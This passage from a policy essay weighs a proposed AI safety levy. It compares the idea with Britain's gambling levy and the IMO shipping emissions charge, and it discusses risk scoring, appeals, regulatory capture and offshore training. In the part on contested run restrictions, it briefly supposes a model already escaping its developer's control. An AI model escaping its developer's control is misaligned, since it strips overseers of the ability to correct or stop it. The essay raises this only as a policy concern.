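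The president could also veto it, and CNA reports that Donald Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, far more than the Democrats have. The public is more supportive of a tax. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies.

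States could act first, depending on what Trahan's rewrite of the July bill allows. As introduced, the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state levy that relied on compulsory risk scores might well count as one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the version Trahan outlined on 19 November would let more protective state laws survive, although she hadn't yet released the full text.

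### Britain's gambling levy

Britain recently replaced voluntary payments by gambling companies with a compulsory levy for research, prevention and treatment. For years, the companies had to give something to approved organisations as a condition of their licences, but they could choose the amount, and some gave as little as £1 a year. Most of the money went to a charity, GambleAware, which commissioned treatment and research. Critics argued that the companies had too much influence over this work because they could withdraw their donations, whatever the charity's intentions.

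The Gambling Act 2005 let ministers impose a levy, but they did not do so until April 2025. Before that, the threat of a levy backed up the voluntary system. Online operators pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings paid out), high-street betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%, and other businesses pay as little as 0.1%. Ministers expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year.

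The Act limits what the money may be spent on, and the government has divided it by purpose:

| Purpose | Share | Who commissions the work |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 50% | The NHS in England and its counterparts in Scotland and Wales |
| Prevention | 30% | Public health bodies |
| Research | 20% | Mainly UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder |

The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the levy but can spend it only with the consent of ministers and the Treasury. The companies have no vote on who receives it. This separation is the feature most worth copying, because a researcher whose findings embarrass a gambling company no longer risks losing that company's donations. AI safety research is in a similar position to gambling research before 2025. Much of its funding comes from developers, which can reduce their support when priorities change, as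 OpenAI did with its promised compute.

The change also disrupted the charities that GambleAware funded. GambleAware announced in 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026, and the charities had to find new commissioners with different procedures. A levy authority could avoid some of this disruption by guaranteeing existing safety grants for a year or two after it takes over.

The gambling levy is a very weak deterrent because its rates reflect the harm associated with each type of gambling and each sector's costs, not a company's own conduct. A careful online casino pays the same percentage as a careless one. In this respect, the levy resembles the flat charge in an AI scheme. It is also too new for anyone to know whether the research has improved or fewer people are being harmed.

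### Who scores, who awards and who hears appeals

The gambling levy is based on yield, which accountants can measure, so it needs no risk assessor. An AI authority has more decisions to assign, and a body that makes one of them well may have a conflict of interest in another.

| Decision | Suitable body | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | A public authority, advised by assigned assessors | Neither has a budget that depends on the fees |
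| Rate and benchmark | The legislature, or the authority within legal limits | Published calculations and notice of changes |
| Research grants | An independent research funder | Outside reviewers who declare their interests |
| Disputed bills | A tribunal separate from the authority | Technical experts and a deadline |

The case against giving developers votes on the board is unusually strong in a balanced scheme, because every vote on a rival's score would change how much the representative's own company pays or receives. Developers do have information the authority needs, such as which security measures slow down research, but they can provide it through an advisory panel with published minutes, without being given control.

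Excluding employees isn't enough, because assessors also depend on developers for work. A levy could borrow rules from the U.S. House of Representatives bill. A large developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. Verification organisations would have to report their sources of revenue and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on which organisations deserve a licence. According to the summary from Trahan's office, Congress's auditor would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

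The bill would make large developers publish audit reports with sensitive passages removed. A levy authority should publish its scores in the same way, along with the formula, each developer's payment and every grant. It should keep secret any detail that would help a thief, such as a faulty lock at a data centre.

Keeping developers' data secret is harder to justify under a balanced formula, because each developer's bill depends on the others' data. Banks objected to their contributions to the Single Resolution Fund on these grounds. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the fund's board could protect competitors' business secrets but had to disclose enough, for example in anonymous totals, for a bank to check its own treatment. Anonymous totals protect each bank's data because there are thousands of banks. If there were only two AI developers, each could calculate the other's score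 exactly from the average, so it is simpler to publish the scores from the start.

Because the fund has so few payers, the authority should probably hold back the whole disputed amount when a developer appeals, until the tribunal decides. Suppose Developer 1, the largest in the five-developer example, argues that its score should have been 0.6 instead of 0.8. If it wins, its net payment under the balanced formula falls from $180 million to about $47 million, and the other four developers owe the missing $133 million, which they may already have spent. The Swedish agency held back about 3.5% of its charges for corrections and appeals in 2024. The same share of this fund's $1.86 billion in gross fees would be $65 million, about half of what this appeal would need.

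A developer should pay the levy while it appeals, because it can get the money back with interest. A dispute over whether a run may go ahead needs different rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model first but would then have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. That protects developers better against a mistaken order, but even a few days' delay could be too long if a model were already escaping its developer's control.

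### Whether large developers would shape the rules

A safety levy is an obvious target for regulatory capture, in which the companies that an agency regulates come to steer it. The largest developers employ most of the people who understand frontier training, can afford to comment on every draft, and gain if the rules burden their rivals. For example, a scoring system that demands 200 pages of documents might cost a developer of any size $20 million a year, which is 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $200 million one.

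Anthropic's bill is a case of a likely payer writing the rules, but it doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, because a company can want real regulation and still prefer a version that suits it. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

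The usual reply is that size thresholds exempt small companies from the scheme. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill targets only a handful of companies. Thresholds protect university laboratories and start-ups that adapt other people's models, but they don't help a serious challenger, which crosses the threshold just as it begins to threaten the established developers and has the least money to spare. The authority could phase in the paperwork for such a company, but not the risk fee.

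If the authority publishes its scoring guide, explains each change and lets outsiders propose alternatives, a rule that favours one developer's methods is easier to spot. Universities and public-interest groups rarely have staff to spare for reading the guide and raising objections, so the levy could pay for some of them to take part. It could also fund competitive salaries for the authority's own experts, who would otherwise depend on the developers for their next job. These measures would reduce capture by developers but wouldn't eliminate it. The remaining risk is a good reason to minimise discretion over large sums by putting a formula in the statute, which is harder to manipulate in private than a committee's judgment.

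### Training abroad

If the levy applies only to training on a country's own territory, a developer can rent a data centre elsewhere. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may shop for the jurisdiction with the lowest tax and move their computation offshore. This is practical, since Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers have used restricted chips by renting computing power in overseas data centres, a loophole the US Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule in November 2026. A developer would move a run to escape a $300 million fee if moving cost less than that and the other country offered enough power and chips.

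To sell a model in the country, a developer would have to pay the levy on the compute used to train it, wherever the training took place. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign providers that put models on the European market. An authority can't force a foreign data centre to admit its assessors, but it can assign the maximum score to any training run they aren't allowed to inspect.

The charge can't exceed what the market is worth to the developer. A country where a model earns $50 million in profit can't collect a $300 million levy, because the developer would leave. Each country could instead charge a share of the levy equal to its share of the model's sales. A country with 5% of sales would collect $15 million. If countries with 70% of sales took part, they would collect $210 million, and they could raise the rate by about 43% to collect the full $300 million.

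Charging by sales also misses a model that the developer keeps for its own research, which may be the most dangerous kind. A levy on domestic training would catch that model unless the developer trained it abroad. The two charges therefore work best together, with a credit so that nobody pays twice for the same training run. Neither reaches a foreign developer that gives its model away, although the authority could bill the cloud companies that run the model for customers.

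### Shipping's attempt at a global charge

Shipowners can register a vessel in almost any country, so shipping has faced the relocation problem for decades. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, drafted an emissions charge that would apply to ships wherever they are registered. The charge is part of the Net-Zero Framework, which would cover oceangoing ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes. These ships produce over 85% of the sector's emissions (PortNews, *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027*, 2026).

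The version that governments approved in April 2025 sets two limits on greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy. For 2028, the stricter limit is about 77.4 grams per megajoule and the looser one about 89.6. A ship pays $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. For example, a ship that burns about 25,000 tonnes of fuel oil in the year uses a billion megajoules of energy. If it emits 93.3 grams per megajoule, it owes $1.21 million for its emissions between the limits and $1.42 million for those above the looser one. A ship that emits less than the stricter limit allows earns credits that it can save or sell. The payments go into a fund that rewards ships using very clean fuels and helps poorer countries with the transition.

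The International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework is close to a global feebate with a reserved fund, but governments have not adopted it. In October 2025 they voted 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that the United States had threatened tariffs and port taxes in response to the measure. Even if governments had voted to adopt it, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have overturned the decision by objecting in writing.

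Support recovered somewhat in 2026. At a meeting in the spring, 59 countries backed the framework as the basis for further work, while 51 wanted to reopen it, some of them to remove its carbon price, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. The United States had already asked the IMO to drop the framework, as National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports. After further talks in November, the committee decided not to resume the session at which it could have voted. Negotiations will continue in 2027, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). The rules would take effect 16 months after adoption, so even if the committee adopted them in January 2027, they would not apply until May 2028.

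Control of the money has been one of the hardest points to settle. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that the fund faced strong opposition even after negotiators proposed changes and a new name. Japan suggested replacing the pricing structure with contributions that shipowners would direct themselves, but observers said other countries "robustly rejected" the idea. A Chinese proposal that included reward payments reportedly received broad support. An international AI levy could avoid part of this dispute if each country kept and spent its own receipts under common rules. Countries without frontier developers would then have less reason to join.

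The opponents included Panama and Liberia, whose ship registers depend on owners who can register elsewhere. The United States is home to several leading frontier AI developers, and its government has threatened to retaliate against a charge on another industry. It could respond the same way to a European levy on market access. If the United States refused to join a global agreement, the agreement would leave out many of the most important training runs.

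Regional rules may still change what companies want. The EU and Britain already have similar rules for shipping, and cash.ch reports that German shipowners supported the global framework because they now face stricter requirements than their competitors. American developers that had to pay a European levy might likewise ask Washington to charge everyone else.
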